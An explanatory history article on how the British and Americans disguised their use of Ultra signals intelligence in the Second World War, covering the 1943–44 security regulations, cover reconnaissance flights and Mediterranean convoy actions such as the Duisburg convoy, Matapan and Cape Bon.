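# How the Allies hid their use of Ultra: cover stories for action on decrypted signals

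## What was Ultra, and how could using it give it away?

Ultra was the intelligence that Britain and the United States drew from reading enemy high-grade ciphers in the Second World War. The word was also a security marking that senders put in any message carrying or mentioning this intelligence. In the war against Germany and Italy, most of it came from Bletchley Park, the English country house where the Government Code and Cypher School turned intercepted radio messages into readable text, called decrypts. *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1993) puts the staff there at about 120 in 1939 and about 7,000 at the beginning of 1944. Hinsley was a member of that staff and later became the official historian of British intelligence in the war.

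A decrypt was of little use until somebody acted on it, and the enemy could see many of the actions. If bombers kept finding convoys whose routes only a few Italian and German officers knew, those officers would eventually ask how the Allies had found them. The Allies therefore gave their actions other apparent causes, such as a reconnaissance aircraft that flew within sight of the convoy before the attack, a spy's report, or a bearing on a ship's radio. A cover story here is a false but believable account of how the Allies learned what they acted on. Parts of it could be true. The aircraft really did see the ships, but the Allies had to hide why they had sent it there.

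### The machines, and when Bletchley could read them

The German armed forces enciphered much of their radio traffic on Enigma, an electro-mechanical machine with a keyboard. As the operator typed, current ran through a set of wired wheels that turned with the keystrokes, and a lamp lit to show the enciphered letter. A receiver whose machine had the same settings could decipher the message. Codebreakers called those settings the key, and also called each network that shared them a key. By Hinsley's count, the Germans at one time ran about fifty Enigma keys for the army, air force, navy, railways and secret service, and they changed the settings daily. They expected some machines to be captured, but thought a captured machine would let an enemy read only one key for a short while.

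They were nearly right, because Bletchley had to start again every midnight. It searched for the day's settings with the Bombe, a machine that Alan Turing and others developed, drawing partly on a Polish forerunner. The staff had usually broken the highest-priority keys by breakfast, and for the rest of the day they could read each message on those keys as it came in.

The Italian navy's C-38, a cipher machine made by Hagelin, was "a baby" compared with Enigma, in Hinsley's phrase. It mattered because the Italians used it for messages about shipping in the Mediterranean, including the ships that supplied Rommel's army in North Africa. In his lecture *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, Hinsley (1992) counted 600 C-38 decrypts in July 1941 and 4,000 in July 1942.

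These sources became useful later than many people suppose. Gilbert (2013) places the break into the German air force's busiest Enigma key on 22 May 1940, but in the 1992 lecture Hinsley dated the start of Ultra's contribution to the war to the spring of 1941, almost a year later. During the fighting in Norway and France, the British had plenty of decrypts but lacked the secure procedures and experience to use them. The table follows the 1992 lecture, which is more careful about dates than the 1993 version. Hinsley gave the later version as a talk to non-specialists and, according to a letter in *The German Enigma Cipher Machine*, did not know at the time that a journal would publish it.

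| Cipher | When Bletchley could read it |
|---|---|
| German air force Enigma | Regularly from spring 1940; of practical use from spring 1941 |
| German naval Enigma (U-boats) | June 1941 to January 1942, then again from December 1942 |
| German army Enigma (North Africa) | Mid-September to the end of November 1941; one key again from April 1942, both within about a day from June 1942 |
| Italian C-38 | From the end of June 1941, regularly and without much delay |
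| German teleprinter ciphers ("Fish"), between Berlin and senior commanders | First important link regularly from the end of May 1943 |

### Why the source was fragile

The gap in the U-boat row began when the German navy gave its Atlantic boats an Enigma that used four wheels at once instead of three. Bletchley could not solve it from February to December 1942. For much of that time most of the boats were off the American coast. When they returned to the convoy routes in the autumn, with their signals still unreadable, Allied losses there rose steeply. Whatever the Germans' reason for adding the wheel, a change prompted by suspicion could have done similar harm.

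The Germans could have made their signals safer without a new invention. Many of the first breaks into Enigma depended on mistakes by operators, above all in the air force, so stricter procedure alone would have closed some of the ways in. Another remedy was to use book ciphers, which are older than cipher machines and work from printed lists of code groups. The Italian army, navy and air force brought in new ones between June and November 1940, and Bletchley could not read them afterwards. Hinsley judged that if the Germans had received any confirmation of their occasional suspicions, making their system safe would have been "not easy but not impossible".

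The damage would also have spread well beyond the place where the slip occurred. The Germans used the same Enigma machine, with different keys, in Russia, France, Africa and the Atlantic, so an officer who lost faith in it because of a sinking off Libya would have lost faith in it everywhere. British and American authorities warned in their joint security rules that a leak at one point might "dry up the source all over the world". *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT* (communications intelligence), a review an official wrote for the US Communications Intelligence Board after the war, reproduces these rules.

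American generals had an example to support the warning. According to HistoryNet, agents of the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime American spy agency, tried in April 1943 to steal cipher material from a wastebasket in the Japanese embassy in Lisbon. General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, insisted to the president that the attempt had alarmed the Japanese into changing their military attachés' cipher around the world, and that American codebreakers could not read the new one. The damage is Marshall's claim, and the story has since become a legend in the intelligence trade, but it shows that he thought one clumsy act in one city could lead an enemy to change a cipher worldwide.

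### Four ways for the secret to escape

In 1944 the British and American governments issued common regulations for Ultra, in March for Europe and the Mediterranean and in July for the Pacific and Asia. The July text, the War Department's *Security Regulations for Special Intelligence* (1944), lists four ways an enemy might learn that his ciphers were unsafe: obtaining a document, intercepting a message, getting information from a prisoner of war, or noticing an "ill-considered action" based on the intelligence. The March text lists the same four.

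Most of the remaining rules guarded against captured documents, intercepted radio messages and prisoners who might talk. The regulations forbade any operational headquarters below an army group to keep original Ultra messages. Special Liaison Units, the small teams that delivered Ultra to commanders, logged every copy and, at those lower headquarters, took it back and destroyed it. A commander could hold a message for only hours, or less if the enemy was close. Ultra travelled by radio only in ciphers that both countries' experts had approved. To limit the number of people who could reveal the secret, the Allies "indoctrinated" only a few officers at each senior headquarters, which meant telling them officially what Ultra was and authorising them to receive it. The Allies also tried not to post those officers afterwards to places where the enemy might capture them.

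None of these precautions could hide the action itself. A commander could burn a decrypt, but the enemy would still find out that his tanker had sunk, where it sank, and how soon after sailing. The Allies could only try to control how he explained the loss, which was the main purpose of cover stories.

Cover stories could also help protect Ultra from interrogation and interception. Aircrew were likely to be captured, so the July regulations required briefing officers to give pilots only details that reconnaissance or another source could have supplied, and to name another source whenever practicable. A pilot who believed the cover story could reveal nothing more damaging under interrogation. In November 1941 Churchill worried about a British naval signal from Malta that gave details of an Axis convoy. The Churchill Centre (2013) quotes Stewart Menzies, head of the Secret Intelligence Service,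 as replying that the signal was based on an aircraft sighting, which "quite naturally corresponded" with the decrypts. An Italian who read the signal would have learned of a real aircraft sighting.

The regulations also assume that the enemy knows the Allies are listening. Every army in the war expected others to intercept its radio, but evidence of interception could still do harm if it showed that a particular code had been broken. Allied Force Headquarters' *Security of information derived from Field Intercept Sources* (15 May 1943) gives the clearest explanation, though it deals with a lower level of secrecy. This memorandum concerned what the British called Y, the interception and study of enemy radio traffic in the field, including low-grade codes. It pointed out that the Germans might well suspect that an intercept unit was at work on their front and do nothing in particular about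 it, since that was a general hazard of war. But if they learned that the unit had picked up the exact location of P.G.R. Afrika, one of their regiments, on the night of 22 to 23 February, they would know that somebody had read a coded message. They would then change that code, and probably every code built in the same way.

The difference is how many explanations the evidence allows. One side can know that the other is listening to its radio and still believe that the other understands very little. Knowledge of an exact position on a particular night, in this example, has only one explanation. A cover story therefore had to give the Germans a second explanation for a particular event, good enough that nobody felt compelled to accept the first, without having to persuade them that their radio was private. By the same reasoning, cover would be hardest to provide for an action so exact that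 no aircraft, spy or prisoner could plausibly have made it possible.

### Who had to believe the story

Cover stories mainly had to convince the enemy, who judged them by what the Allies seemed able to do. An aircraft sighting, for example, was credible where Allied aircraft could plausibly have been.

Cover stories also had to convince the Allies' own troops who did not know about Ultra, a far larger group than those who did. These troops might be captured, and they talked and wrote things down. They also had to trust the information enough to risk their lives on it, so a story designed only to mislead the Germans was not enough. Hinsley recalled that in the Mediterranean, the crew that sighted a convoy did not know headquarters had sent them where they would see it, so they believed the sighting was their own.

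The British and Americans also had to hide Ultra from partners they had not admitted to the secret. French troops fought under the American-led Sixth Army Group in the last campaign in Europe, and the group's Ultra officer wrote afterwards that the French could not "be allowed to suspect the existence of ultra". When a decrypt bore urgently on French operations, the officer and a colleague could usually put together an approximately correct story from agents' reports, air reconnaissance and similar sources. The French could not check the source, and for about six months they protested at the Americans' estimates, which put the enemy facing them at a quarter of French strength when the French thought it was four times as great. In time they came to trust the figures. The officer's report, which USCIB quotes, is an American's account of French opinion, but it shows that an ally who cannot know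 why an estimate is good may reasonably refuse to believe it.

Britain began sending the Soviet Union summaries of signals intelligence a week after the German invasion of June 1941. According to Hinsley, it said the information came from senior German officers, who were passing it out through Switzerland. One reason for hiding the source was that decrypts showed the Germans were reading Russian ciphers, so they might read anything Moscow repeated by radio. The cover story did not convince everyone for long. Around the time of the battle of Kursk in 1943, a Soviet agent inside Bletchley was handing over the decrypts themselves.

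### Cover, silence and inaction

An officer could protect the real source by giving a false one, by passing on an order without saying where it came from, or by leaving the intelligence unused. The last two had the advantage of not needing an invented story, but they are easy to confuse with cover.

The 1943 memorandum from Allied Force Headquarters gives examples of silence and cover, including one that shows both. In it, an intercepted message shows a German battalion begging for ammunition that will arrive late. To exploit the battalion's weakness, the commander can use silence, ordering an attack without giving his troops any information. To warn them that a supply convoy may be on the road, he can use cover, telling them that a prisoner has described the route and hours such convoys normally keep. This story changes the source and makes the timing less exact. Similarly, if an intercept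 shows that the enemy has put off an attack by two hours, the troops hear that reconnaissance has seen a large concentration and that they should be ready within the next three hours.

The same memorandum shows a weakness in keeping silent about the source. Officers had habitually credited intercepts to an unnamed "reliable source". By May 1943 the enemy had worked out what the phrase meant, and the headquarters banned it. A reader who has seen enough reports that conspicuously omit their source can learn something from the omission. The memorandum's conclusion was that "Camouflage is the only other expedient", and examples followed.

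Withholding intelligence from one's own side could also do harm. After the war, a joint committee of Congress examined how Washington had handled Magic, the American name for intelligence from Japanese diplomatic ciphers, before the attack on Pearl Harbor. In passages that USCIB reprints, the majority found that officials had treated breaking the codes as more important than the information it produced, and had left many policy-makers ignorant of the most pertinent facts about Japan. This complaint was fair, because intelligence is useless if it reaches nobody who can act on it. The committee also thought that a sufficient paraphrase would have protected the source, though that may be optimistic given what the Germans inferred from "reliable source".

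When Ultra alone had revealed a target, the 1944 regulations barred a commander from attacking it unless someone had arranged reconnaissance or other camouflage. Without that cover, he had to let the ship go, so the enemy had no attack to explain.

In 1941 the British used decrypted naval Enigma signals chiefly to steer Atlantic convoys around the U-boats. Even without a sinking or an air attack, this left traces that the Germans could notice. As Hinsley pointed out, the number of U-boats at sea was rising while the number of convoys they sighted was falling, and the German navy could count both.

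## What exactly did the rule require?

The European regulations of 15 March 1944, which took effect on 1 April, set out the rule on acting on Ultra in five short paragraphs. As USCIB reprints them, they required a commander to camouflage any action based on Ultra so that the enemy could not conclude from the action that it rested on "Ultra Intelligence alone". He could not attack a specific sea or land target that Ultra had revealed unless he had also undertaken "appropriate air or land reconnaissance". A momentary tactical advantage did not justify any risk to the source. The remaining paragraphs covered how to word orders and brief pilots.

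The wording varied across three related texts. The British regulations that the Americans accepted in June 1943 were the direct forerunner. The Pacific version of 10 July 1944 is the U.S. War Department's *Regulations for Maintaining the Security of Special Intelligence* (1944). The US Navy had its own instruction, CSP 1805, which is quoted in the *Security Regulations* (1946) of STANCICC, the committee through which the State Department, Army and Navy coordinated this work after the war.

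| Text | What the enemy must not conclude | What must precede an attack on a specific target |
|---|---|---|
| British regulations, in the 1943 agreement | That the action came from Ultra alone | Air or land reconnaissance |
| Europe, March 1944 | That the action came from Ultra alone | Air or land reconnaissance |
| Pacific, July 1944 | That the action came from Ultra | Air or land reconnaissance, or other suitable camouflage |
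| US Navy, CSP 1805 | That the action came from Ultra alone | Reconnaissance or other suitable camouflage, "where at all practicable" |

The drafters probably used "alone" to set a test that a staff officer could apply, which was whether somebody who knew nothing of Ultra could fully explain the action. They are unlikely to have meant to exempt actions based only partly on Ultra, because a German who concluded that the Allies had combined a decrypt with an air photograph would have changed his ciphers just as quickly. US Army officers put the test that way in a 1946 draft, which required an action to be "capable of being fully accounted for by other means". The draft appears in STANCIB's *Joint Meeting of State-Army-Navy Communication Intelligence Board* (1946), the minutes of the board above STANCICC. If this reading is right, the Pacific text lost little by dropping "alone".

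Its more important change allowed commanders in the Pacific to use "other suitable camouflage measures" instead of reconnaissance, though the regulations did not list them. The drafters probably added this option because American submarines hunted in waters where no Allied aircraft could plausibly have been.

Neither 1944 text defined "appropriate" reconnaissance. USCIB also reprints American rules of August 1945 for lower-grade intelligence, which come closest to a definition. They required reconnaissance to take place "sufficiently in advance of the proposed action" and in a way that would make the enemy believe it had supplied the basis for the attack. So the enemy had to be able to see the flight, and it had to be early enough for a force to have acted on its report.

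The 1944 texts required a commander to undertake reconnaissance, but their wording did not require the reconnaissance to find anything. The Germans could see an aircraft without knowing what its crew had seen, so they might still accept a flight that found nothing as the explanation for an attack. It was unlikely to satisfy the Allied pilots who had to attack the next morning.

The reconnaissance clause covered only specific sea and land targets. A general who moved his reserves because of a decrypt had to camouflage the move, but he did not have to send an aircraft first.

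### Why a quick gain was no excuse

The rule included the clause on momentary advantage because the Allies could lose the source on every front through one slip. A local commander saw the tanker or ammunition dump in front of him and had no way to judge how much reading the same ciphers mattered to Allied forces in the Atlantic.

Naval members of a STANCICC subcommittee attacked this reasoning in January 1946, when they reviewed a British draft with a similar prohibition. They pointed out that a commander often cannot know in advance that an advantage will be momentary, and that a tactical success may have far-reaching strategic results. They had a point, because the clause gives no way to tell a momentary advantage from a lasting one. It also leaves open whether a great enough advantage would justify some risk, though the camouflage clause, which applied to "any action", suggests that in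 Europe it would not.

### What pilots, troops and staffs could learn

The European and Pacific texts set the same limits on what pilots could learn and restricted them to details that the operation needed, but only the Pacific text told briefing officers to name another source. Lewis Powell, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, went to North Africa with an American bomber group. In *ULTRA Memoir* he described roughly the state of mind that the clause on what pilots could learn was meant to produce. He remembered thinking that some information had come from RAF Coastal Command's reconnaissance aircraft, as it often did, "but I really did not know".

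Orders needed more care because the enemy could capture them. To use Ultra through a headquarters that did not receive it, a commander had to translate the intelligence into an operational order. The order could never contain the precise time, date or place of an enemy operation, or the name of a ship that Ultra had revealed. The Pacific text extended the ban to the names of tactical units, but limited it to names revealed "only" by Ultra, so an order could name a ship that a prisoner had also named. Any such order sent by radio had to be in a high-grade cipher.

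The units that received the messages could tell that something was missing. At XXIV Corps, an American formation in the Pacific, the intelligence chief wanted to see and evaluate all the Ultra himself. The corps's security officer reported that the corps would oppose any policy that made it rely on the vaguer version of Ultra in operational messages.

There was a separate exception for order of battle, the record of which enemy units are where and how strong they are. This information stays useful for weeks, and a staff cannot plan without it. The British text of 1943 had banned any reference to Ultra in any summary, however small the circulation. From 1 April 1944, officers in Europe could put order-of-battle facts from Ultra into ordinary secret documents after a "suitable lapse of time", once the enemy might reasonably suppose that the Allies had learned them some other way.

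The Pacific text was stricter. It required that the enemy be able to attribute the information to sources he knew the Allies had, and that the theater commander authorize its release. The first condition is a good one, because a delay helps only if another source, such as a prisoner from the regiment in question, could have revealed the fact in the meantime.

### From decrypt to order: an invented example

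Suppose Bletchley sends this decrypt to an army commander in Italy in June 1944. The message, the places, the division and the order below are all invented.

> Fuel train for 399th Division, 220 tons, reaches Valmora siding 0340 hours 14 June. Unloading complete by 0600. Anti-aircraft guns for siding arrive 15 June.

The commander wants a wing of fighter-bombers to destroy the train, but nobody in the wing is cleared to know about Ultra. His staff would have to take roughly these steps.

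1. They ask for reconnaissance, on 13 June, of the whole railway between two larger towns, Altera and Corvo. Valmora lies between them, but the request does not mention it. The aircraft flies low enough for the Germans to notice.
2. The crew photographs a few wagons and fresh lorry tracks at Valmora. The siding now has a second source, so the order can name it. Had the photographs shown nothing there, the staff could have ordered an attack on any traffic along the line, with a smaller chance of hitting the train.
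3. They go through the decrypt one detail at a time and keep only what the photographs could support.

| Detail in the decrypt | What becomes of it in the order |
|---|---|
| Valmora siding | Stays, because the photographs show it |
| 0340 to 0600 hours, 14 June | Becomes "first light", an ordinary hour for an air attack |
| 220 tons of fuel | Becomes "wagons and lorries" |
| 399th Division | Disappears |
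| No guns until 15 June | Becomes a routine warning of anti-aircraft fire |

4. They write the order.

> At first light 14 June attack wagons and lorries at Valmora siding, photographed 13 June. Expect anti-aircraft fire. If siding is clear, attack rail traffic between Altera and Corvo.

5. They send it in a high-grade cipher if it must go by radio. The wing's briefing officer shows the pilots the photographs, and the decrypt goes back for destruction.

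A German who captured this order would find only information that the crew of 13 June could have supplied. The pilots would fly in expecting guns that the commander knew were not there. The timing is the weak point because, although "first light" is vague, the aircraft would still arrive while the fuel was on the siding. The order can only make that look like luck.

### Five methods of disguise

The regulations set a standard and left staffs to find ways of meeting it. USCIB sorted the ways they found into five methods:

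1. Carry out air or land reconnaissance before acting against a specific target.
2. Pass the intelligence on as the product of another source: a prisoner's interrogation, a sighting that someone had telephoned or radioed in, a deserter's information, or an agent's report, which could be authentic or "manufactured".
3. Find lower-grade signals intelligence that points the same way, such as Y reports on smaller units, and credit that.
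4. Put conclusions drawn from Ultra into intelligence summaries and similar papers, in words that give no hint of where they came from.
5. Issue operational orders that leave out the source and every exact detail that could lead back to it.

Only reconnaissance was sure to leave something for the enemy to see. Crediting information to a prisoner or a Y intercept mainly reassured the Allied officers who had to believe it, and the enemy would learn of the false source only by capturing a document or a person. Summaries and orders gave no false source, so they relied on readers not asking where the information came from.

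The First Allied Airborne Army, which planned parachute and glider landings, used the fourth method most systematically. For each planned operation, its staff wrote two estimates of the German air force's likely response. One was based entirely on Ultra and went to the general staff. The other was written in general terms and went to corps commanders and divisional intelligence officers.

### How the rule grew

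Early in the war, British officials disguised all the high-grade signals intelligence they sent out as information from secret agents, according to Brigadier John Tiltman, a senior British codebreaker whom USCIB consulted. This might deceive a reader in Whitehall, but it could not give the Germans a false explanation for a bombing raid. The British were using cover for military action based on the intelligence by November 1941, when Menzies reassured Churchill about the signal from Malta.

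By the spring of 1943 the British had written regulations to address both problems, presenting the rules as lessons of experience. The regulations made the commander-in-chief in each theatre personally responsible for seeing that everyone obeyed. Under them, the name "Ultra" applied only to intelligence sent out from the United Kingdom. Material from Delhi, for instance, was called "Sirdar". The regulations of March 1944 cancelled the other names.

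The Americans adopted the British text at the end of a quarrel over what each side was hiding from the other. Benson (1997), in *A History of U.S. Communications Intelligence during World War II*, traces the quarrel to December 1942, when the US Army refused to let Alan Turing see a speech scrambler at Bell Laboratories. The Americans' biggest complaint was about Enigma. General George Strong, the head of US Army intelligence, wanted the intercepted German messages so that his codebreakers could work on them near Washington. The British replied that solving Enigma outside Britain was too dangerous.

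On 7 March 1943 the British Chiefs of Staff set out terms under which American commanders would receive the intelligence they needed for their operations and both countries would obey the same regulations. Ten days later the War Department was studying whether to end all exchange of intercepts with Britain.

The two sides reached an agreement in May, and the U.S. War Department (1943) approved it on 15 June. An American party would solve Enigma keys in Britain, Washington would receive the intelligence it wanted, and all British and American recipients would follow the British regulations, which were attached as an appendix. Either country could propose changes later. The common rule was part of a bargain over access, but it was probably not hard for the Americans to accept. USCIB records that the American services had written their own rules soon after Pearl Harbor, and that by May 1943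 these were practically identical to the British ones.

The European text of 1944 kept most of this, in places almost word for word. Besides making the concession on order of battle, it slightly tightened the British clause on camouflage by dropping the opening words "In general".

### Who could permit an exception

As written, the European text allowed no one to excuse a commander from the reconnaissance clause, although its drafters did include exceptions to other rules. An army group commander could admit a corps to Ultra if it was operating independently, and London or Washington could approve extra recipients. For lower-grade intelligence, the American rules of 1945 required reconnaissance only "whenever practicable". The European clause on Ultra targets had no such phrase, but it did let the commander decide what counted as "appropriate".

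The Special Liaison Unit at each headquarters reported to London, held the special ciphers and oversaw the security rules. Its commanding officer could advise the commander-in-chief directly on using Ultra safely, but had no power under the 1943 agreement to forbid an attack.

American headquarters in Europe also had an Ultra representative, whose duties included advising on how to use the intelligence without endangering the source. According to a postwar army study in the records of the National Security Agency, there were about 28 of these officers. Only two were regular soldiers, and lawyers made up the largest group. They were on detached service, outside the ordinary chain of command, and the study found that this made it easier for them to enforce security on officers who outranked them.

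The US Navy openly left the decision to the officer taking the action. Under CSP 1805 he had to weigh the danger to the source against the tactical advantage, and provide cover where he could. After the war the Army and Navy argued over which approach to keep. The Army members of the STANCICC subcommittee predicted that any relaxation would lead to "multitudinous ill-considered and harmful" uses. The Navy members answered that only the area commander, who was watching the enemy's reactions, could judge each case.

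When STANCIB discussed the question in February 1946, two naval captains cited the submarine campaign and the kamikaze raids as cases where the looser reading had been necessary and had worked. Both were defending their own service's practice, and the minutes give no details. The board preferred the Navy's version, on condition that it include provisions for drastic punishment, but agreed to accept the Army's if the British insisted.

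Popular accounts often reduce the rule to "never act without cover" and treat it as fixed. Macfilos (2021), for example, states that the principles governing the liaison units "never varied throughout the war", and takes them from *The Ultra Secret*, the 1974 book by F. W. Winterbotham that brought Ultra to wide public notice. In that version, the liaison officer took back every message as soon as the recipient had understood it, but the 1944 texts let recipients keep messages longer.

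The slogan is a close summary of the European rule on attacking particular ships and dumps, although some American air commands there later struck such targets with no special cover. In the Pacific it holds only if "cover" can mean almost any suitable camouflage. It is wrong for the US Navy, whose officers could attack without cover if none was practicable and they judged the target worth the risk.

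## How did reconnaissance flights hide the reading of convoy signals?

In the Mediterranean, the British were sending aircraft ahead of their attacks well before the 1944 regulations required it. Most of the supplies for Rommel's army came by sea from Italy, and Malta, the British base about sixty miles south of Sicily, lay close to the routes. The Italians knew that aircraft from the island searched those waters, so they had no reason to be surprised when one appeared over a convoy. Commanders took advantage of this by sending cover flights, which were reconnaissance flights meant to be seen near a target already known from Ultra.

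Reconnaissance was also a believable source because it was a good one, and an Italian officer who blamed his losses on British reconnaissance aircraft would often have been partly right. In a paper in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Air Intelligence* (1997), the RAF historian Sebastian Cox ranked reconnaissance with signals intelligence as one of the two most valuable sources of British air intelligence in the war.

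### From decrypt to attack

The clearest description of the procedure is Hinsley's answer to a question after his 1993 talk. The procedure began with a decrypt, often of a C-38 message, which might give a convoy's route and sailing time. A small staff in Cairo, and later in Algiers, then chose targets, because the decrypts could reveal more ships than the British had the means to attack. Hinsley imagined the staff choosing which five of seventeen ships to attack first and which five second.

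For every ship they chose, the staff had to put an aircraft or a submarine where it would sight the ship, without letting the crew know why. Before anyone could attack, the crew had to report the sighting by radio, and the Germans and Italians had to intercept the report.

The radio report mattered as much as the aircraft. Lookouts on a convoy might miss an aircraft, or see it and hope that it had missed them. A transmission from close overhead showed that the aircraft had found the convoy, and it gave the Italian naval staff in Rome a time from which to measure the British response. The report could explain British cruisers arriving seven hours later from a port six hours away, but not after only two hours, because they must then have sailed before the aircraft found the convoy.

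The Italians were probably better at reading these reports than the British realised. The naval historians O'Hara and Cernuschi (2013) found in *The Other Ultra* that Italian naval codebreakers could often read the low-grade codes of British aircraft in less than an hour, which the British did not know at the time. This is compatible with Hinsley's account, because the British needed the Italians only to hear an aircraft transmitting near a convoy and infer that it had sighted the ships. If the Italians could also read the position it reported, the cover was more convincing than its planners knew.

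A reconnaissance flight gave the enemy an explanation for the attack that followed, but it also warned the convoy. A commander who knew the British had seen him could change course, ask for fighters or turn back. The staff therefore had to avoid arranging the sighting too early, and they could never be sure the convoy would still be there when the attackers arrived.

The crews of cover flights also took a risk, because the enemy had to see them. Cox reports that in early reconnaissance over northern Europe, Bomber Command lost 8 aircraft on its first 48 missions, and the loss rate over France rose above 40 per cent in 1940. These were not cover flights, and conditions off Sicily were different, but the losses show how dangerous reconnaissance could be even for crews who were trying to avoid notice.

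### Searches of empty sea

A crew that found a convoy on every flight might wonder how headquarters always knew where to send it. According to many popular accounts, the British avoided this by also sending two or three other aircraft to search areas where they expected no ships. Those crews found nothing, as often happened on real searches.

Sending extra flights to empty areas would make the success rate less suspicious. Suppose, as an invented example, that headquarters sends ten flights to convoys it knows about, and nine find them. Airmen comparing notes in the mess would see nine successes in ten, far too many for a search of open sea. If headquarters also sends three flights to empty areas for each of those ten, the airmen would see nine successes in forty. Headquarters would also have to share out the convoy areas among crews, since a crew that always drew them would still notice.

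Sending decoy searches makes sense, but the evidence for them is weaker than for the cover flights themselves. Hinsley did not mention decoys when he described the standard procedure. He did say that Malta had only three reconnaissance aircraft. If that was ever true, one cover flight and two decoys would have used all of them, so decoy searches on that scale could have been routine only when the island had more aircraft.

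Real failures to find convoys also helped, unintentionally, to hide the reading of signals. At the start of November 1941, six Swordfish torpedo bombers of 830 Squadron searched for a convoy and did not find it. Warships from Malta sailed on the night of 1 November and also returned without making contact. One Swordfish did not return, and its three crewmen drifted for seven days until an Italian ship picked them up. Italian interrogators could then ask them how the British chose where to search.

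### The Duisburg convoy

The warships that had come back empty-handed were Force K, made up of the light cruisers *Aurora* and *Penelope* and the destroyers *Lance* and *Lively*. They had reached Malta on 21 October under Captain William Agnew. A week after the failed sortie they destroyed an entire convoy, which the British named after its largest ship, the German steamer *Duisburg*. Defense Media Network's *Force K Annihilates the Duisburg Convoy* gives this sequence:

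| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Early November 1941 | Decrypts tell Admiral Andrew Cunningham, the British naval commander in the Mediterranean, that seven supply ships are to leave Naples for Tripoli on 7 November. The information goes on to Malta. |
| 8 November, afternoon | A Martin Maryland reconnaissance aircraft sights the convoy about 40 miles east of the toe of Italy. |
| 5:30 p.m. | Force K leaves Malta. |
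| 9 November, 12:39 a.m. | *Aurora*'s radar detects the convoy. Agnew moves his ships so that the moon silhouettes it. |
| 12:57 a.m. | *Aurora* opens fire. |
| 2:05 a.m. | Agnew breaks off, short of ammunition. |

Force K sank all seven supply ships and a destroyer. Its own damage amounted to a few splinter holes in one destroyer.

The decrypts had made the attack possible, but Agnew sailed without knowing that the escort included two heavy cruisers, *Trieste* and *Trento*, and ten destroyers, a much stronger force than his own. His main advantage was radar, which the Italian ships lacked.

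The Maryland's sighting was enough to explain the interception to anyone in Rome who checked the times. The aircraft found the convoy in the afternoon, Force K left harbour early in the evening, and *Aurora* made contact a little over seven hours later. Agnew still had to estimate where the convoy would be by midnight, but a competent navigator could have done that from its position and course, and radar gave him some margin for error.

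The battle also gave the Italians a more pressing matter to explain, their confused defence of the convoy. The Italian naval staff had known that British warships were back at Malta, but from experience it feared aircraft more than ships at night, so it had arranged the convoy to defend against air attack. When the shells began to land, Captain Ugo Bisciani, who commanded the close escort, mistook Force K for Italian ships and thought the attack was coming from the other side. The masters of the merchant ships believed that aircraft were bombing them and kept steaming in a straight line. Admiral Bruno Brivonesi brought up the heavy cruisers from about three miles astern, but smoke hid the British from them.

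The Italian navy removed Brivonesi and Bisciani from their commands, though courts of inquiry later cleared them. Twelve warships had failed to save a single merchant ship from Force K's four ships, so the obvious question was how they had fought. Force K's arrival probably seemed easy to explain, since an aircraft had seen the convoy. Some Axis officers suspected Italian treachery in losses of this kind, which also drew attention away from the ciphers.

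### Cape Matapan

Eight months earlier, Cunningham had faced a harder problem because he had to hide the movement of a whole fleet. In late March 1941 he learned from a few Italian and German decrypts that the Italian battle fleet was about to sail against the convoys carrying British troops and supplies to Greece. His battleships were at Alexandria in Egypt. Hinsley pointed out that a fleet there might have 750 or 1,000 miles to cover and would need some notice to arrive in time.

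At noon on 27 March a Sunderland flying boat sighted the Italian ships. Later accounts say the flight was carefully directed, which gave the Italians a visible reason for whatever the British did next. The Japanese consul in Alexandria might also report that the fleet was preparing to leave, so that afternoon Cunningham went to a golf club where the consul could see him, carrying a suitcase as if he meant to stay the night. His flagship had advertised a party for that evening. After dark he slipped out of the club, went aboard and sailed.

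On the night of 28 March, off Cape Matapan in southern Greece, Admiral Cunningham's battleships caught part of the Italian fleet at close range. The Italians lost three heavy cruisers, two destroyers and about 2,300 men.

The Sunderland could easily have spoiled this. Admiral Angelo Iachino, the Italian commander, knew from the sighting that he had lost surprise, and codebreakers aboard his flagship told him that a British aircraft carrier was at sea, so he might reasonably have turned for home. After some discussion, the Italian naval headquarters let the operation go ahead, partly to show the Germans that the Italian navy was willing to fight.

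### The cruisers off Cape Bon

In December 1941 a sighting made two Italian cruisers turn back. The Italians were so short of fuel in Libya that they decided to carry some there in the fast light cruisers *Alberico da Barbiano* and *Alberto di Giussano*, with barrels packed so tightly on deck that the stern guns could not fire. The cruisers left Palermo in Sicily on the afternoon of 9 December. At 10:56 p.m. a British aircraft, sent to the area because of Ultra, found them and began to shadow them. An hour later Admiral Antonino Toscano turned back because he had lost surprise, British radio traffic suggested that an air attack was coming, and the sea was getting rougher.

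This was a mixed result for the British. The fuel did not reach Libya, but the cruisers returned to port undamaged despite an air attack on the way, and could try again. Toscano's superiors criticised him severely for giving up.

He sailed again on the evening of 12 December. The British already knew the plan from C-38 decrypts, and the RAF sent a Wellington bomber on a reconnaissance flight to disguise how they knew. Four destroyers, three British and one Dutch, happened to be sailing from Gibraltar to Alexandria. They were ordered to increase speed to 30 knots and intercept.

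An Italian aircraft had spotted these destroyers off Algiers that afternoon and put their speed at 20 knots. The naval staff in Rome calculated that even at 28 knots they would not reach Cape Bon, on the Tunisian coast, until about 3 a.m., roughly an hour after Toscano was due to pass. But the destroyers went faster than that, and Toscano was running an hour late and had not told Rome.

At about 2:45 a.m. the Italians heard an aircraft overhead, a Wellington with radar that reported their position to the destroyers. Half an hour later Toscano reversed course, for reasons nobody has fully explained, and ran towards the destroyers, which were close inshore and invisible against the land. The destroyers torpedoed both cruisers within minutes, and more than 800 Italians died.

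The destroyers' voyage was better cover than an invented story would have been. They had a genuine reason to pass Cape Bon, and the Italian staff had tracked them but miscalculated. Only their increase in speed still needed a cover story, and the reconnaissance aircraft provided one.

### Which flights were certainly cover?

The fact that an aircraft sighted a target after Ultra revealed it does not show that the British sent the aircraft to hide Ultra. They also needed reconnaissance for ordinary reasons, such as checking that a convoy had not changed its route, and a single flight could serve both purposes.

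Of the three battles, Cape Bon has the strongest evidence that the flight was arranged as cover. The source usually cited for the Wellington's purpose is Hinsley's abridged official history, which he wrote with access to the intelligence records. For Matapan, the decrypts and the sighting are well established, but the claim that the flight was arranged as cover comes from later writers.

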